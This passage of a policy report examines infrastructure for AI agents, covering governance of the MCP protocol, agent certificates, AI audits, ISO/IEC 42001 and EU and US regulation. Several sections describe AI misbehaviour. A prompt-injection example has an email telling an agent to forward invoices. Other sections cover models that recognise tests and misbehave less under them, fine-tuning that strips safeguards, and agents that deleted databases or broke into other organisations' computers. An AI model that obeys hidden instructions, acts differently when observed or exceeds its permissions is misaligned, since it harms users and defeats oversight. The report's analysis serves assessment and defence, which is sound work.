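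One proposed remedy was to let clients start only verified servers that came with a manifest, a standard description of what to run. Anthropic replied that the issue was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and each application's developer is responsible for protecting them. The project later clarified its security policy accordingly.

Anthropic's position is partly reasonable. The setting exists to start programs, and someone who can already edit a user's files can often do harm in other ways. But agents and websites can also influence settings, and thousands of application developers will not all write equally good protections. A check in the shared software would cover all their applications. It would also stop every existing local server from starting until its developer had published a manifest, and Bucknall and colleagues expect such a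 change to become harder with each new server.

### Who controls the protocol

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open software projects. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. Bucknall and colleagues compare the Agentic AI Foundation's structure with that of the IETF, the open body of engineers that develops TLS.

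| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Any individual can join the technical work, and there is no membership | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but organisations pay to join the foundation |
| Choosing leaders | A nominating committee of 10 randomly selected participants fills most senior posts | Eight top-tier companies each appoint one member of the governing board and one of the technical committee |
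| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | MCP's two lead maintainers have lifetime appointments |
| Removing leaders | Twenty eligible participants can demand a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote | The community has no formal way to remove a leader |

The eight companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter allows at most eight top-tier members. The next tier shares one seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the original projects, can each veto new projects, additional top-tier seats or changes to the charter.

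Some of these rules are unusual even for the Linux Foundation. Its foundations for cloud software and for the AI toolkit PyTorch give smaller members board seats and do not cap the top tier. PyTorch's lead maintainer also has no fixed term, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. In MCP, only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules.

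Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could use this power to favour their employers' products, block a feature that helps a competitor or decline to add an inconvenient security measure, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. Unhappy developers can copy the code and start a rival protocol, but most of the large companies that might support a rival already back MCP.

The foundation presents itself as much more open. Nalley (2026), who chairs its board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that it had 146 members by February 2026, that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and that all members can join its working groups, including one on identity and trust. He also credits the foundation's neutrality for an extension to MCP that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together. These are real opportunities to take part, but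 attending a meeting does not give anyone a vote.

A better argument for concentrated control is that it is fast. Two maintainers can settle a disagreement in a day, and a small group can impose a security measure that most developers would rather postpone. Bucknall and colleagues accept that such control may be helpful or even necessary for MCP's security. They also acknowledge faults in the IETF, where companies pay staff to take part as "individuals" and the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards in the 2010s.

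The history of TLS supports both sides. Browser makers, a small and unelected group, forced through many of the improvements in web security. But the standard they enforced was written by the open IETF, which refused a banking group's request to keep an unsafe method. The speed argument would be more convincing if MCP's leaders had used their power to remove dynamic registration quickly, and if they promised to give up some control once the protocol matures. The veto expires after three years, but the cap on top-tier seats and the lifetime appointments have no end date.

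### Names, certificates and ways to undo

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that training agents to behave well will not be enough. They compare it to driver training, which makes roads safer but does not replace traffic lights, number plates and emergency lanes. They propose several shared systems outside the agent itself:

- **Identity binding** links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under certain conditions, such as a criminal investigation.
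- **Certification** lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how independently it may act and how it handles private data.
- **Agent IDs** distinguish one running copy of an agent from another. If an agent splits a harmful task among several helpers, their IDs could lead investigators back to it.
- **Incident reports** let people and other agents report harm that the agent's developer can't see.
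- **Rollbacks** cancel or reverse an action, as a bank can with a fraudulent payment.

They also propose separate channels for agent traffic, so that a website could shut out agents during an attack without also shutting out people.

Some of these systems would be harder to introduce than others. An agent ID is of little use until other parties recognise it, a bootstrapping problem that has delayed many internet standards. A company can benefit from rollbacks on its own systems immediately, even if nobody else has them. But a rollback cannot make a secret private again once someone has read it, and easy reversals could make developers and users less careful about preventing mistakes.

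Certification has a bad precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because dubious sites had more reason to want it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can establish.

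### Certificates that depend on an agent's tools

Ziling Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes adding a hash of an agent's tool list to X.509, the certificate format that TLS uses. Suppose a company approves an agent to write and test code, and the agent later acquires a web browser. An ordinary credential would remain valid. Under the proposal, the new list would produce a different hash, the certificate would stop working, and a person or organisation would have to approve the agent again. The proposal would also let an agent issue certificates to its helpers, but only with permissions no broader than its own.

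For open-source tools, the hash also covers the code. It would have shown that version 1.0.16 of the fake Postmark package differed from the previous version, but not whether the change was harmful. For closed tools, the hash covers only the public name, version and description, so a company could change what happens on its own server without affecting the certificate. Frequent updates would also require frequent approvals, which tired staff might grant without checking.

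Another design records permissions in more detail. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) describes a system that his company, MolTrust, has run since March 2026. In his example, a bank issues a signed record that lets an agent place orders with one shop but keeps the agent out of the shop's administration pages. The record limits the value of each purchase, allows 20 requests an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and expires after three months. Anyone can check the signature, but the shop decides whether to act on the result.

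Both designs come from small companies and need other parties to adopt them. Larger bodies are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A related concept paper proposes work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. According to Kroehl's summary, one problem it raises is that companies often treat agents as generic software accounts with no identity of their own. NIST has also asked for comments on agent security. The concept paper and the request for comments are useful first steps, but they give developers nothing to implement.

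The IETF works more directly on the technical details. In 2025 its OAuth group took up the document-based method that MCP now prefers. Another group began work that year on a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. The program's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the website uses the key to check the signature. This could prove which company's agent sent a request, but it would not by itself identify the user who sent the agent. A separate OAuth draft proposed naming both the user and the agent in the token. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it is not a standard until the IETF approves it.

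### What a Let's Encrypt for agents could check

AI agents can already use MCP and A2A to exchange messages, OAuth to get access, and web certificates to check which domain they have reached. Developers still lack a widely accepted certificate for agents, a service that issues such certificates free and automatically as Let's Encrypt does for websites, a common way to trace an action through several companies, and a standard way to reverse it.

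Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automatic tools for scanning and certifying MCP servers. They would also add a warning in the official software kits when an agent connects to an unverified server, and have governments or large companies insist on verification for critical uses. This copies the combination that spread HTTPS. They caution that this approach can work only after someone has defined the security features, many of which are still undefined.

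Some narrow checks look possible now. Software can determine by trying whether a server lets an anonymous program register any return address, and whether it requires a login before running a tool. A service could issue a short-lived certificate for these two properties and repeat the tests automatically before renewing it.

The tests would need to become more reliable. Zhou and colleagues checked by hand the 379 alarms raised by the software they used and found that 54, about one in seven, were false. Many of these false alarms arose because the software stopped following redirects after five steps, which engineers can fix. Other checks needed a person to look at the approval page. Outsiders also could not test most servers, so operators would probably have to run part of the test themselves, as websites do when they prove control of a domain.

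Such a certificate would say nothing about whether the server's tools are honest. The fake Postmark server could have passed both tests.

### The permitted mistake

Better identity checks would not stop an agent from misusing permission it already has. Suppose a user lets an agent read and send email to sort an inbox. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The client is genuine, the token is valid and the user allowed the agent to send email. A log would correctly show which agent sent the invoices, on whose behalf and when.

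A fake bank site with a valid web certificate shows a similar gap, but a person still decides whether to type in the password. An agent holds the credential and makes that decision itself. Zhou distinguishes the tools that determine what an agent can do from the instructions and other text that influence what it chooses to do. Certificates can cover the tools fairly well, but the text is harder to certify because it changes with every conversation and an attacker may have written some of it.

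Agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Stein cites incidents in which agents in ordinary use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

Asking a person to confirm each risky action helps. Since July 2026, an MCP server has been able to pause a call and request confirmation without keeping a connection open, for instance before a database command that would delete data. But Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore requests that are too frequent or hard to understand.

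Narrow permissions are more dependable because they limit the damage even when the agent makes a bad choice. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward invoices by email. An agent limited to 20 purchases an hour of up to €50 each can waste at most €1,000 an hour. Narrow permissions work best for single-purpose tools, whereas permission to click a mouse covers almost anything a person could do at the same screen. By Stein's estimate, tools for open-ended environments, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, made up about 45% of downloads.

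## Shared tests and certificates for AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A certificate for a tool server could cover a few narrow properties, such as whether the server requires a login. A bank or hospital buying an AI model wants to know much more, including whether the developer manages risks competently and whether the model will behave as promised. So far, standards bodies and audit firms have found it much easier to certify a company's procedures than its models' behaviour.

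### From company policies to outside audits

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such policies. Most of these policies name a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and set a threshold for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several of the largest developers, a developer whose model crosses the threshold adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can help by confirming that the developer's tests measure the right abilities.

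Under these policies the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Browsers, by contrast, warn users when a website has signed its own certificate.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor might check. Each company writes its own standards, the promises are voluntary, and the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish.

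The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the accord does leave these points undefined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale that would make such differences visible, ranging from an audit of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

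### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which a company controls its use of AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to address them, conduct internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.

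Certification firms, not ISO, issue the certificates. The firm's auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from Schellman, Desai's firm.

The standard sets no pass mark for models. A company that finds its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice could judge the risk acceptable under its own criteria, record the decision, review it every year and keep its certificate. An auditor might question that judgement but need not test the chatbot. A certificate can also cover only some of a company's products or offices, so buyers have to check its scope.

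The certificate is still useful because a company that keeps no list of the models it uses cannot fix them quickly when somebody finds a flaw, as the owners of forgotten certificate lists discovered after the eMudhra incident. But good procedures are only indirect evidence of good results, and DigiNotar had also passed its audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage of an AI system's life, and come with clear instructions and concrete recommendations. It also asks for empirical evidence that the assessment method works. There seems to be little evidence yet that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have fewer AI failures than similar companies without them.

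### Europe's late standards

Under the European Union's AI Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested from the European standards bodies and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough.

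In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. In October 2025 they released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment and shortened their procedures so that the main standards could be ready by the end of 2026. EU lawmakers have since postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

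Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers at the Commission pointed out in 2024 that international AI standards tend to address risks to an organisation's own goals, while the EU AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A bank might regard an unfair loan decision as a small risk to its business, even though the rejected customer could lose a home.

### The Appia Foundation

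The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, aims to turn broad standards of this kind into criteria that an assessor can apply. Its 13 initial members included three large AI developers (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, the payments company Mastercard, and firms that assess or insure AI. Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were not among them, although all but Amazon signed the White House accord three months later. No government agency or consumer group was an initial member either.

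Appia's specifications have two layers. Requirements and Guidance covers what a company must achieve, and Assessment Enablement covers how to check it. For example, a requirement might be that a model resists instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The assessment layer would then have to specify how many attacks to try, what kinds, which tools to connect, and what counts as a failure. Armilla, an insurance firm and Appia member, argues that many existing frameworks list desirable outcomes or controls, but fewer offer criteria an assessor can use.

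Appia's members write its specifications in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, a member that certifies AI systems. Certifiers will earn more if the specifications require paid assessments, and developers will save money if their models already meet the criteria. The CA/Browser Forum also lets companies help write the rules that bind them, but browser makers can impose stricter ones. Appia's closest counterparts to browser makers are insurers and members that buy AI, such as Mastercard and Siemens. An insurer that relies on a worthless certificate has to pay the resulting claims, so it has good reason to want strict tests.

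### A bank that buys a model

Appia plans to reduce these costs by letting customers reuse their supplier's evidence. Suppose the owner of bank.example buys access to a model that will answer its customers' questions and summarise the documents they send.

The bank can reuse some of the supplier's evidence almost unchanged. If the supplier has tested whether the model helps people make nerve gas, the bank has no reason to repeat the test. The bank can also reuse evidence about the supplier's data security. But the supplier cannot have tested whether the model describes the bank's fees correctly, and a general test for bias shows little about how the bank's own loan applicants will fare.

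The size of the test matters too. Suppose the supplier tried 3,000 requests for a customer's private data and the model refused them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The supplier can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. If the bank receives 100,000 such requests a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 100 leaks. This calculation also assumes that the bank's customers and attackers ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did.

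Evidence that was valid when the bank signed the contract can also stop being valid:

| Change | Evidence the bank can keep | Evidence it needs to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Audits of the supplier's procedures | Every test of how the model behaves |
| The bank trains the model further on its own records | Audits of the supplier's procedures | Every test of how the model behaves |
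| The bank lets the model make payments | Tests of what the model knows | Tests of hidden instructions, and of the harm they could do |
| The bank replaces the supplier's filter | Tests done without any filter | Tests done with the old filter |
| The bank starts serving customers in Greek | Results for the languages tested | Results for Greek |

Even a little further training can weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023 a Princeton-led team removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by much less.

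Giving a model new tools changes the damage from a failure, even if the failure rate stays the same. Suppose one in 500 documents with hidden instructions misleads the model. If the model only writes summaries, the result is a wrong summary, which a clerk may notice. If it can also make payments, a criminal who sends 1,000 such documents can expect about two unauthorised transfers. The failure rate may also rise, because the model now has more instructions to follow and more ways to go wrong.

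A model, a payment tool and a filter may each pass their own safety tests and still make a dangerous product together. Web certificates avoid this problem because an unbroken chain of valid signatures from a trusted root is enough to validate them.

Software could at least detect when evidence no longer applies. OpenAI's list of what an outside evaluation should disclose already includes the exact system, its tools and the software that ran the test. A signed report could contain a hash of those details, as Zhou proposed for an agent's tools. The bank's software could then compare it with the hash of the system in use. If they differed, the bank would know to test again, but not whether the new system was worse. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the bank also has to trust the supplier about which version is running.

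The bank could ask to stay on the tested version, but it would then miss improvements and security fixes. Frequent updates are practical only if the bank can repeat most of the tests automatically, just as 90-day web certificates became practical once programs could renew them.

### How far to trust the tests

Making a test easy to repeat helps only if the test is good. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A review led by the Oxford Internet Institute supports this. Its 29 experts examined 445 tests of language models in 2025 and found that only 16% of the papers behind them used statistical methods to compare the models' results. Many of the papers also gave vague or disputed definitions of what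 they set out to measure, such as "harmlessness".

A model may also be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mix of both, made up of 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work from 61 datasets, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one test and one example of ordinary use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The figure for human judges was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

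There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, although a model can recognise one without doing so. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the automated test conversations. When researchers suppressed parts of the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

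Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of them (5% of the remaining 20%), and the assessor will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five. A larger test would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. More realistic tests would help, as would sampling conversations from ordinary use, though customers may object to outsiders reading theirs.

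Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain by requiring them to place a specified file on it. Recognising the check doesn't help an applicant cheat, because anyone who can place the file controls the domain. An AI model, however, can pass a behavioural test without having the property the assessor cares about. This is probably the biggest technical obstacle to a certificate for safe behaviour, and agreeing on a common format will not remove it.

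### Who pays, admits and removes the assessor

Even a good test needs somebody who will report a bad result. Certificate authorities and AI auditors both usually depend on fees from the companies they check, but the parties that can remove a certificate authority are different from those that can remove an AI auditor.

| | Certificate authority | ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | Outside tester of an advanced model |
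|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The website, or donors in the case of Let's Encrypt | The company that wants the certificate | The developer, donors or a government |
| Who admits it | Browser makers' root programs | Usually a national accreditation body | Usually the developer, by granting access |
| Who can remove it | Browser makers | The accreditation body | Usually the developer, by withdrawing access |
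| What outsiders can check | Every certificate in the public logs | The certificate, but rarely the full audit report | Whatever the tester and developer publish |

An AI developer can stop inviting a tester it dislikes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this one of several criticisms of AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. A website can similarly leave a strict certificate authority for another, but it cannot persuade Chrome to keep trusting a careless one.

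One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether any of the staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that the question does not cover people who left recently or are waiting for a job offer. During one assessment of Anthropic by the testing organisation METR, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question was still "no". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the checklist did not require METR to reveal them. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

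AEF-1 also requires testers to disclose a competitor's ownership stake, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling a tester. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that the interpretability company Goodfire would assess OpenAI's systems from inside OpenAI. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and there is no evidence here that the investment has affected Goodfire's work.

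Disclosing testers' connections to AI companies takes little effort and excludes nobody. One objection to excluding everyone with a recent connection is that it could leave the work to people who do it badly, because few people can test the most advanced models and many of them learned how at AI companies. In medicine, two US heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

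Changing who chooses the assessor would do more. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI and others also work with government testers in the US and Britain. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. If that body also assigned them, an assessor could publish a bad result without losing the next contract, though the body would need protection from the industry as well as money.

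Some of the groundwork for shared tests and certificates has begun. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether it should become a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) includes plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published by its AI Office, reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that such evaluators need.

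Uninvited researchers could also catch what an official assessor missed, as they did with Symantec and eMudhra. Anyone can search the certificate logs, but someone who probes an AI product for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use and lose their account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for this work. It recommends a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith.

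### The seal that attracted the wrong sites

The web has already tried certificates for good conduct. Chan and colleagues cite a 2006 study of one, TRUSTe's privacy seal, by Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard University. From a list of more than 500,000 popular websites, he compared those that held the seal with the rest. He judged their conduct using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs automatically visited sites, downloaded their software and signed up with fresh email addresses to measure how much junk mail arrived.

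By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, which had more opportunity to misbehave. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that the worst candidates had the most reason to apply. Suppose a seal costs 1 unit, and brings 2 units of extra business to a well-known honest shop and 5 to a dubious one that nobody would otherwise trust. If the certifier catches a share *d* of dubious applicants and keeps their fees, a dubious shop's expected gain is 5(1 − *d*) − 1. It will apply unless the certifier catches at least 80% of dubious applicants. If the certifier catches fewer than 60%, the dubious shop can expect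 to gain more than the honest one.

The study has limits. Nearly 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, and the comparison cannot show that the seal made any site behave worse. TRUSTe certified that a site followed its privacy policy, so a certified site could send a great deal of junk mail if its policy disclosed this. Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor, which he disclosed. But later evidence supported his view of TRUSTe's checks. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews.

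An AI safety certificate would be most prone to adverse selection if it were voluntary, cheap and easy to earn. Well-known developers can sell their products without one. ISO/IEC 42001 should be harder to abuse because it costs more than a web seal and involves real audits, but nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison for AI companies.

### Sound rules for outside assessment

Making an audit compulsory reduces adverse selection, because bad companies can no longer be the only ones audited, but it does not make the audit useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. To avoid these failures, lawmakers would have to base the scope of an assessment on the risks,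 include harms to people who never bought the product, and prevent a company from using a favourable report as a shield.

The center cites a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools as its example of a scope that was too narrow. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. But the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. A team including researchers from Cornell University examined 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since many may not have used a covered tool, and outsiders could not tell which had.

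Enforcement was weak as well. City officials looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. When the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) predicts stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

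Desai adds that assessors should disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept independent reviews. They also should not judge controls they helped to design. A new offering from the US accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC meets another need by retesting AI agents every quarter. That is about as long as a Let's Encrypt certificate lasts, but a developer can update a model several times in that period.

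### Reporting failures in confidence

Some failures will appear only in use, however good the assessments are. On 4 August 2026 an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange to which companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify other affected organisations, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice, sometimes with tests or detection rules that others could run. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

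If a hidden instruction caused a bank's model to send money to a fraudster, the bank could report the case without telling its customers or competitors. Analysts might notice that three other banks had lost money in the same way and publish a test for the flaw. Because reporting would not hurt the bank's reputation, it would have more reason to report early and to include attacks that nearly succeeded.

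Certificate authorities work under nearly opposite rules. They must explain their mistakes publicly, and they accept this because browsers can stop trusting an authority that conceals them. Public reports also let outsiders spot a company that keeps making the same mistake, as Entrust did. Members of a confidential exchange could know about such a company but be unable to warn its customers.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. Pilots have a strong incentive to use it because US regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. But the system does not take confidential reports of accidents or crimes. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings, and regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a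 pilot's licence. SAFE would give AI developers a similar confidential reporting system, and its draft deliberately leaves enforcement to others.

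## Who could refuse unsafe AI, 2023 to 2026

A safety certificate changes little unless somebody refuses products that lack one. Nobody in AI has the reach browsers have on the web, but regulators, government buyers, cloud companies, app stores, model-hosting sites and insurers can each refuse some products.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has some of the strongest formal powers. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers cover any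 company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office can hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys in under three hours by changing its own software. The Commission cannot block a model that way, so it has to ask the provider to act and can fine one that refuses.

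The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameters by the word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments is just above the threshold. Providers of such models must address risks that include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

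The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods, but Europe has not finished writing any for this purpose. In the meantime, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write its own safety framework, test its models and report serious incidents. The code names some risks that every signatory must consider, but each company chooses most of its tests and the levels of risk at which it will act.

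Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman mentioned the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. By 6 December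 it was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The EU AI Office's staff is small for the task. Soares reports that it has 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

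Refusing a major model would also disrupt the European companies and public services that had built on it. They would have to find another, much as Dutch lawyers and councils had to replace DigiNotar's certificates. The United States might retaliate too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

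### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

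Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

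The states require each company to follow the rules it writes for itself rather than a common method. A developer can set a lenient threshold in its framework and still comply fully, although competitors, journalists and customers can read the framework and criticise it.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to do so. Cooley (2026) sees the requirement as a shift from describing how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. After the audit, the developer has 30 days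 to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with ISO/IEC 42001.

None of these laws gives a state the power to block a release, and the fines are low for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest first fine would be 0.005% of that, while the European maximum would be 3%, or $600 million. New York originally set its penalties ten times as high as they are now, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and lowered them to bring its law closer to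 California's.

### Voluntary tests in Washington and a pass mark in Beijing

The federal government has a common test but does not require developers to take it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, so outsiders can't see what the test measures. Trump had postponed a broader version of the order in May. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the final order creates no licences or permits.

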